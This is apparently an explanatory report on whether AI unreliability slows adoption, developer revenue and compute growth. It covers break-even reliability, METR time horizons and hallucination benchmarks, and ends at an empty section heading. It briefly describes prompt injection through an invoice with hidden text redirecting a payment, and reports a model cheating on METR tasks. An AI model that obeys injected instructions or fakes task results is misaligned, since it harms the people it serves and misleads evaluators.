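# Trustworthiness, AI adoption and the revenue that pays for compute

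## What is the claim that trust limits AI's growth?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them. The models write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. They also make mistakes, often odd ones. A model that has just solved a hard mathematics problem may then recommend a book that doesn't exist. Firms, government offices and professionals who must answer for their work have good reason to be careful with them.

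Some researchers think that this caution could slow the development of AI itself, because better models need more computing power and customers pay for part of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that consumers still trust AI little on average and many enterprises struggle to adopt it, so developers are betting huge sums on uncertain returns. If the revenue does not come, companies may cut their spending sharply. The computing power used for training, which has grown about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. Bengio and colleagues present this as one possible bottleneck and consider much faster progress plausible too. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*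 (2025) goes further, claiming that advances in AI depend almost entirely on people continuing to use it, because funding follows users.

Spelled out, the argument has five links:

1. AI models make errors or behave unpredictably.
2. Buyers therefore hold back.
3. Held-back use means lost revenue for the companies that develop the models.
4. Lost revenue means less compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve customers.
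5. Less compute means slower progress.

A corollary follows. If errors slow AI down by this route, then research that makes AI more reliable and more honest speeds it up.

If trust limits AI's growth, some safety research might speed up AI progress. This is awkward for people who fund or do that research, since many of them took it up because they worry that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. The personal blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Researchers proposed it in 2017, and about five years later it proved crucial to making chatbots useful. Others would count the same effect as a benefit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents safety research as a way to help people "embrace AI with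 confidence", and also warns that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. For a funder on either side, the size of the effect matters at least as much as its direction, because a tiny acceleration is a poor reason to drop useful work or to fund it.

### Errors and reliability

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot asked when the local swimming pool closes might say nine o'clock without hedging, though no timetable gives that hour.

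*Reliability* is broader. It means how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated runs, inputs and conditions. A customer-service system that understands "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is unreliable, even if it scores well on a test that uses only the first wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrow their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They ask whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether its confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm those failures do.

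Systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistent they are. For each task, Rabanser's team scores consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A system that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while a system with an even chance of success on every task scores 0, though both are 50% accurate. An office can work with the first system because it soon learns which tasks not to give it.

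Two more terms describe honesty about uncertainty. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. *Abstention* means that a model declines to answer when it does not know.

The argument requires that errors persist unless someone works on them specifically. If they faded by themselves as models grew, lack of trust would stop limiting growth, and reliability research would speed it up only a little. The early evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Bengio and colleagues judge that systems have generally become more reliable and less likely to hallucinate, but that mistakes remain common on complex tasks and no combination of methods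 yet gives the reliability that critical uses require.

### Trust and the cost of checking

*Trustworthiness* means the properties that justify relying on a system: reliability, honesty about its own uncertainty, and security. *Trust* is what users feel. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) likewise treats trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system and trust as a characteristic of the user. A driver who follows a faulty satnav into a river trusts a system that isn't trustworthy. Another driver might ignore an excellent satnav because an older one misled her. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) uses the standard names for these mistakes, misuse and disuse.

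A weak point in the argument is that researchers can improve a system's trustworthiness, but buyers act on their impression of it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that people may blindly accept or completely reject a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market rewards speed to launch and user engagement, and that buyers cannot tell responsible products from the rest. If that is right, a developer could make its model much more trustworthy and barely increase its sales.

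*Verification cost* is the time and money that people spend checking an AI system's output before they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym can judge the answer at a glance. But checking its answer on whether a forty-page lease lets the landlord raise the rent means reading the lease, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses this cost to explain why the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. It argues that as systems take on longer and more important tasks, people's capacity to check the work becomes the limit on growth.

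Caution can be sensible even towards a product that is good on average. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) explains this with a bridge. The pylons stand for tasks that the AI model handles correctly, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. Spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who cannot see the pylons and will not risk an average above 6 metres underfoot is right to stay off the bridge.

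If the walker can see the pylons, she can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, so a bridge that was not worth using becomes worth something. Calibration and abstention would do the same for a buyer of AI. This is probably the best theoretical support for the corollary, since honesty about uncertainty opens up use without any improvement in the underlying answers. But a big enough general improvement can open up that use without honesty research. In the bridge example, doubling the number of pylons halves every span, and the average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, which is short enough for the cautious walker to cross blind. Gans accordingly finds that extra calibration is worth less once a model is good enough for blind use.

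### Three kinds of adoption

People discussing AI "adoption" often don't distinguish between whether a firm uses AI at all, how many tasks it uses AI for, and how much it lets AI do unchecked. For example, a small accounting office counts as an AI user once one employee starts drafting emails with a chatbot. A year later, the staff might also use it for meeting notes, spreadsheet formulas and first drafts of client letters, while still reading everything before it goes out. Later still, the office might let an AI system match invoices to orders and pay them without anyone approving each payment.

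That last system is an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or buying a train ticket, instead of only answering. Bengio and colleagues consider agents the more serious reliability problem because people have fewer chances to step in before an error does damage. Trustworthiness also includes security, and agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an AI system mistakes text hidden in material it reads for instructions. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white page telling the agent to pay a different account.

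Trust may matter very little when the office first tries a chatbot. The trial is cheap, the employee reads each draft anyway, and a bad draft wastes a few seconds. Trust matters somewhat more when the office uses AI for more tasks, mostly because there is more to check. When the office stops checking, it loses the safeguard that made the earlier errors harmless.

Gans's model expresses the difference compactly. In it, the net gain from relying on the AI for a task is

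1 − σ²/q

where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is larger when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Suppose σ² is 2. For an email draft with q = 10, the gain is 0.8 and the office should use the system. For an unsupervised payment with q = 1, the gain is −1 and it should not. The model is equally good in both cases.

A survey could find nearly every firm using AI even if distrust still prevented much of its possible use. AI use without human review may also matter most for revenue. An office can use only as much AI output as its staff have time to check, whereas unsupervised agents can work through the night.

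Neither low use nor unchecked use of AI shows how much buyers trust it. Bengio and colleagues attribute the lag between capability and deployment partly to regulatory approval, staff training, integration costs and lack of expertise, none of which better calibration would fix. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into deploying systems that they cannot verify, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Evidence for the second link therefore needs to show that buyers held back *because of* errors and would have bought more, or checked less, had the errors been rarer.

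### From lost sales to slower progress

Wider use of AI can pay for more compute only if it brings in more revenue, and revenue doesn't closely track use. Some people use AI for free, prices change, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers' revenue is probably only a small share of the value AI creates. Developers' sales figures also need some care because they are often given as *annualized revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly rate and can overstate annual sales if the recent period was unusually good.

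Developers then have to spend the money on the right kind of compute. *Training* a model ties up thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Serving customers*, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time somebody asks it, say, to plan a holiday. Developers also use compute for many experiments that never become products. When buyers hold back, some chips that would have served them are free for research today, but developers have less money later to buy the next batch.

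In the AI *reinvestment loop*, revenue pays for compute, compute yields better models, and better models earn more revenue. The critical number here is the *pass-through*, the percentage rise in compute spending that follows a one percent rise in revenue. Cunningham and colleagues assume one-for-one growth at the corresponding step of their model, and note that AI developers' budgets currently depend mainly on investors' expectations rather than sales. Investors might keep funding compute through years of customer hesitation, which would make the fourth link weak. They might also cut funding at the first sign of hesitation, well before revenue fell, which would make the link stronger than it appears from sales figures.

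Economists and forecasters put such loops into *takeoff models*, which quantify how fast AI capability, and sometimes the economy, accelerates as AI automates more work. These models resemble a savings calculator, which uses an interest rate and a monthly deposit to calculate a balance thirty years from now. In the GATE model from the research organisation Epoch AI, investment pays for compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and higher output funds more investment.

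Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, a rule that is useful well beyond their own model. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in reliability raises use by 0.5%, 1% more use raises revenue by 0.8%, the pass-through from revenue to compute is 0.5, and 1% more compute speeds progress by 0.5%. The gain in reliability then speeds progress by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1%. (Better models would then earn more, so later rounds of the loop would add something.) The total effect is much smaller than the effect at any single link, and it would be zero if any link were zero. Even thorough evidence that buyers worry about hallucinations therefore establishes only one of the four factors.

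The last factor is in doubt for a separate reason. Progress, whether measured by test scores or by *time horizon* (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate), comes from better algorithms as well as from compute, and AI systems now help to find those algorithms. Cunningham's group describe a central loop in which better algorithms make more capable AI, which finds still better algorithms. This loop doesn't involve outside customers. A developer that uses its own models for research needs only its own staff to trust them. Compute could still limit the loop, since new ideas need expensive experiments, and in that case customers' money would still matter.

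Even if all five links held, the corollary would not follow from them alone. A developer that loses sales to errors has a strong reason to fix them itself, so reliability research funded by someone else speeds up AI only to the extent that it produces fixes the developer would have missed or found later.

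## How reliable must an AI system be before it pays to use it?

Suppose a shipping firm has an AI system fill in customs forms. Each form is worth $20 to the firm, the system costs $1 per form to run, and a wrong form that nobody catches costs $500 in fines and delays. If nobody checks the forms, the firm makes $19 on each one and loses $500 on each wrong one. Call the value of a task v, the running cost c, the loss from an uncaught error L, and the share of tasks that the system gets right r. The firm's average profit per task is

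v − c − (1 − r)L

and it is positive when

r > 1 − (v − c)/L

For the customs forms, the break-even reliability is 1 − 19/500, or 96.2%. At 95% reliability, the firm loses $6 per form on average.

The threshold depends mostly on how much an uncaught error costs. Doubling the running cost to $2 raises the threshold only to 96.4%, but an error cost of $50,000 raises it to 99.96%, and an error cost of $50 lowers it to 62%. The same system can therefore save money in one department of a firm and lose money in another.

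If an employee reads every form, at a cost of $8 each, and catches 90% of the errors, the average profit per form becomes 11 − 50(1 − r) dollars, which is positive when r is above 78%. The check makes a much less reliable system worth using, but it lowers the maximum profit per form from $19 to $11.

The firm should drop the check when 19 − 500(1 − r) is larger than 11 − 50(1 − r), which happens when r is above about 98.2%. Between 96.2% and 98.2%, unchecked use is profitable but makes less money than checked use.

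This assumes that a caught error costs nothing further, but in practice somebody has to redo the form. If that costs $20, using the AI with a check pays only when its reliability is above 83.8%, though the reliability at which the firm should stop checking hardly changes (98.1%).

A gain in reliability is worth much more to a firm that has stopped checking the system's work. While an employee reads every form, one extra percentage point of reliability is worth 50 cents per form, because she would have caught most of those errors anyway. Once she stops, it is worth $5 per form. If unreliability costs AI developers a lot of revenue, a good part of the loss probably comes from tasks where systems are useful but their work still needs checking.

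### Why long tasks are harder

If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish the job correctly 96.2% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.96% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never fixes them. If it fixed nine in ten, it would finish about 90% of the jobs.

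Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to data from METR, a research nonprofit. METR times skilled people on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI agent several times on each task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length, measured by how long people take. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on the curve is 50%.

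Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

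If an agent's 50% horizon is h, its horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). This gives 0.32h at 80% and 0.0145h, or about a seventieth of h, at 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

On this model, AI systems become dependable well after they give impressive demonstrations. When METR's horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, which would make the delay a little over two years.

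### What METR's measurements show

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The table uses later figures that Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026. Its last column shows the model's predicted 80% horizon, which is 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

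| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 36 min |

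These figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so Mythos Preview's first figure is best read as "at least 16 hours".

Newer models' time horizons are even harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A buyer would count a faked result as a failure, but METR endorsed neither number.

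METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

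Part of the shortfall in the table comes from METR's choice of curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR (2026) tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so the change removes much of the shortfall for that model.

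Still, the failures on easy tasks did happen. Hamilton (2026) argues that even the best systems have a floor of random error. That would matter a great deal to a firm that needs 99.96%, because cutting the work into ever shorter pieces would never get it there. (People have such a floor too. METR mentions research that puts human failure on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100.)

Hamilton also fitted METR's data with a curve in which the failure rate may change during a task:

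exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale, k = 1 means a constant failure rate, and k below 1 means that the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these estimates, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than his earlier constant-rate model predicted.

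The change makes a large difference at high reliability. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is close to most of the measured values, but the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. The agent with a 16-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes under the constant rate. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as Hamilton's, and that the data can't show which is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The horizons at the levels of reliability where the customs firm could stop checking are therefore mostly extrapolated.

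It is also unclear whether agents really become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve could arise if each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others. Agents would fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress later would be mostly easy ones. METR has direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

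Zhao proposes looking at repeated runs to address this, as Rabanser's team did. Over two runs, an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks will pass both runs on 50% of tasks, while an agent with an even chance on every task will pass both on only 25%. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model whose results clearly supported a falling failure rate. For five leading models in the older data, the results were evidence against a falling rate, though this depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

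A buyer can work around an agent that always fails the same tasks only if she can recognise those tasks in advance, and knowing how long a task takes people won't help her much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that very few of them penalize mistakes, which METR acknowledges. A failed run scores zero, however much the same mistake would have cost a business. The tests therefore estimate r in the formula but not L.

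Success rates on real work may also be much lower than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's AI use that their systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

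Naam, a critic of fast AI forecasts, raised the OpenAI figure himself to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Some of the difference also arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might finish up to ten times faster. That would explain a good part of the discrepancy, but not all of it.

METR has also tried to measure a break-even point in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, then calculated the budget up to which an agent gives better value than people. For six models, that budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

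The human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. They could work this way because a bad idea in this contest does no damage beyond wasting some computing time. When errors do so little harm and a test can expose them, an unreliable system can pay for itself if it is cheap enough and sometimes produces a good idea.

### Rare cases and self-driving cars

Driving is close to the opposite case. A mistake can kill someone, nobody can undo it, and many of the difficult situations are rare, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call these rare situations the *long tail*. There are so many of them that together they come up often.

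Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and a self-driving car meets each kind once in a million miles. It will then meet one of them every 100 miles on average. Teaching the car to handle 1,000 of them removes only a tenth of the problem. Early progress is much faster because a few common situations, such as staying in lane and stopping at lights, make up most of driving. People can therefore easily be too optimistic after a good demonstration.

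The human driver has the same role as the employee who reads the customs forms. A car that needs help on one trip in a hundred still needs a driver on all hundred, because nobody knows beforehand which trip that will be. A taxi company therefore saves almost nothing on wages until the car is reliable enough to drive without a driver.

People have long argued about when cars would carry passengers without a driver. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) mentions a bet that Lee, its author, and a friend made in 2010 about the future of autonomous vehicles, which came due only in March 2026. Companies such as Waymo now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in selected cities. Limiting the service area is a form of abstention. The company declines the trips on which it trusts the car less, so it can start earning before the car can drive everywhere.

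Proving that such a car is safe takes a long time too. If a system makes no errors in n attempts, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. The customs firm needs an error rate below 1.8% before it drops its check, so about 170 forms in a row without an error would be enough. If the standard for a car is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, the company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner, but it is only a guide to the rate of fatal ones. A major software update partly restarts the count, since the evidence was about the old version.

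How well the comparison applies to office work depends on the task. A programmer can run tests on AI-written code and reverse a bad change. An agent that sends payments or advises patients is more like the car. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports time horizons for areas beyond software, including self-driving. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

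### Will buyers be too cautious or not cautious enough?

The customs firm knows how reliable its system is, but most buyers have only a rough idea of the average, which can make the system look better than it is, as it did in the bridge example. In Gans's full model, the tasks that an AI system handles correctly lie at random distances from each other, and errors grow with the width of the gaps between them. On average, a user's task falls in a gap twice as wide as the average gap, so the user encounters twice the error that a test would show if it gave every gap equal weight.

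If λ is the number of correctly handled points per unit of distance, the average error that she meets is 1/(3λ). Someone who can't see the gaps should use the system only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

where q, as before, is larger when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Below that threshold she avoids the system altogether, including all the tasks that it would have done well. Her caution tends to last, because someone who never uses a system doesn't find out where it works. She may not even notice when a new version gets better.

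Gans therefore predicts that buyers will avoid using AI for high-stakes tasks for a long time, then adopt it quite suddenly once its average quality crosses the threshold.

Catalini and colleagues instead expect a growing number of tasks to become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because the cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human hours. They also expect good checkers to become scarcer, since firms that automate junior work stop training people who would later have become experts. Using one AI system to check another helps less than it seems to, because both may miss the same errors.

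As mentioned earlier, Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to use AI on such tasks without checking its work. The incentive can be strong when other people bear much of the damage. In the customs example, suppose the shipping firm pays only a fifth of the $500 loss and its customers pay the rest. Unchecked use then becomes profitable for the firm above 81% reliability, and more profitable than checking above about 91%. At 91%, the firm makes about $10 per unchecked form, while it and its customers together lose about $25.

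Both models fit the early success of chat and short pieces of code, but they differ on work that is hard to check. If Gans is right, AI use for such work should stay low until systems improve or reveal their uncertainty, whereas Catalini and colleagues' model implies that it should grow even while error rates stay high. The figures from OpenAI and Google don't show which model is right, because researchers who use AI for their own work are unusually well placed to notice its mistakes.

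The disagreement may be largely about who bears the consequences of errors. A bank that must refund every wrong payment has reason to behave as Gans predicts, while a website that publishes thousands of AI-written product reviews and leaves readers to discover the mistakes has reason to behave as Catalini and colleagues predict. A study of adoption that combined both kinds of business would find a weak link between reliability and use, even if the banks cared about little besides reliability.

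The two models also have different implications for reliability research. Better calibration should bring in new sales where buyers are cautious, but where firms deploy regardless, more reliable systems would mostly prevent harm to other people and add less to revenue. Cheaper checking should help sales to any firm that does check. If the shipping firm halved the cost of its check to $4, it would gain as much per form as it would from a system eight percentage points more reliable.

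## Do hallucinations fade as models improve, or does it take dedicated work?

Larger models learn more facts, so some hallucinations caused by gaps in knowledge should disappear as models improve, without dedicated work. Others arise from the way developers train and test models, and those could persist even in much larger models.

### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a large DeepSeek model when Adam Kalai's birthday was, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

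Their explanation starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of sentences. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't infer Kalai's from other people's and can only guess if the training text doesn't give the date.

Nobody can list all the facts that the training text lacks, but an old idea of Alan Turing's gives an estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher notes 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen yet is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For patternless facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

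error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that appear only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the two middle terms together lower the bound by only about one percentage point.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Pretraining pushes it towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Good calibration at this stage therefore goes together with errors. Writing about people is full of birthdays, so a model that imitates it faithfully will state birthdays too, including wrong ones. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly.

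The theory has limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework defines truth only by the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version can define errors as falsehoods, but this bound still concerns facts without any pattern, such as birthdays and phone numbers, and applies less well to questions about how to lay out a contract.

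Other errors have a different cause, and better models do avoid them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason step by step, spells out the word and gets the correct answer, 1.

### Why later training leaves guesses in place

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a helpful assistant. They could use this stage, called *post-training*, to teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this.

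Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40. If it guesses, it averages 64 and rises on the leaderboard, but gives 36 false answers on average. When wrong answers aren't penalized, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rank it below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

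They propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, and zero if it abstains. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the first expression into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the guessing model's score falls from 64 to −260 while the abstaining model keeps its 60. For the shipping firm with a break-even reliability of 96.2%, the matching penalty would be about 25 points.

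Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to include such penalties. They doubt that adding specialised hallucination tests would help, since a developer is unlikely to give up points on several well-known tests to do well on an obscure one.

The arithmetic of the scoring argument is convincing, but the evidence that it explains how real models behave is weaker. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That fits their account, but it is one model from 2023, and they don't report an experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucinations.

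### Models that know more can still guess

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. It tested them on questions about people and published the results in their system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks. The o3 model answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for the older o1, but it hallucinated on 33%, compared with 16%. Accuracy alone would have made o3 look like a plain improvement. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, answering 36% correctly and hallucinating on 48%.

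Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, has since built a benchmark that penalizes guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses 6,000 questions to test recall across business, law, health, software and other fields, without search tools. One question asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The instructions, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

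Artificial Analysis (2025) reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and an index. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The index adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is Kalai's rule with t = 0.5.

A model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h answers h(1 − a) of all questions wrongly, and this share also equals accuracy minus the index. The table uses these relations to separate wrong answers from abstentions. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are calculated from the index and from the hallucination rate given by the newsletter writer karozieminski.

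| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

A comparison of two Google models comes closest to a clean experiment. In Artificial Analysis's figures from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave little more than half as many wrong answers because it declined to answer much more often. A few months later, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than any other model but nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer.

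Anthropic's models moved the other way. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets 22 more right than Opus 4.7 and about two more wrong. The extra right answers replaced abstentions. Fable is a different line of models from Opus, but Opus 5 also has more right answers, more wrong ones and fewer abstentions than Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.5 mostly by guessing less. Artificial Analysis gave it an index of 44, and its accuracy was outside the top three, where third place scored 65%. Together, these figures imply that it answered at most about 21% of questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. If Astra had guessed as readily as GPT-5.5, it would still have answered 30% wrongly even with 65% accuracy.

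In the newest figures from Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The third-highest accuracy is 66%, so by the same reasoning Carbon answered at most about 12% of questions wrong and abstained on at least 22%, while Opus 5.5 answered at most about 18% wrong. The best index has risen quickly from 4.8 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, although the best accuracy so far is 68%. The questions are hard, and models answer them from memory.

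Small differences between models' scores mean little, because Fable 5.1's own score went from 43 to 46 between two of Artificial Analysis's updates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the equivalent of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark's public questions.

Abstention also has drawbacks that the index leaves out. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which would frustrate most users. Models can also hallucinate while abstaining. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. Its researchers read 64 responses that properly declined and found false or invented claims about related matters in 11.

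### What developers measure in ordinary use

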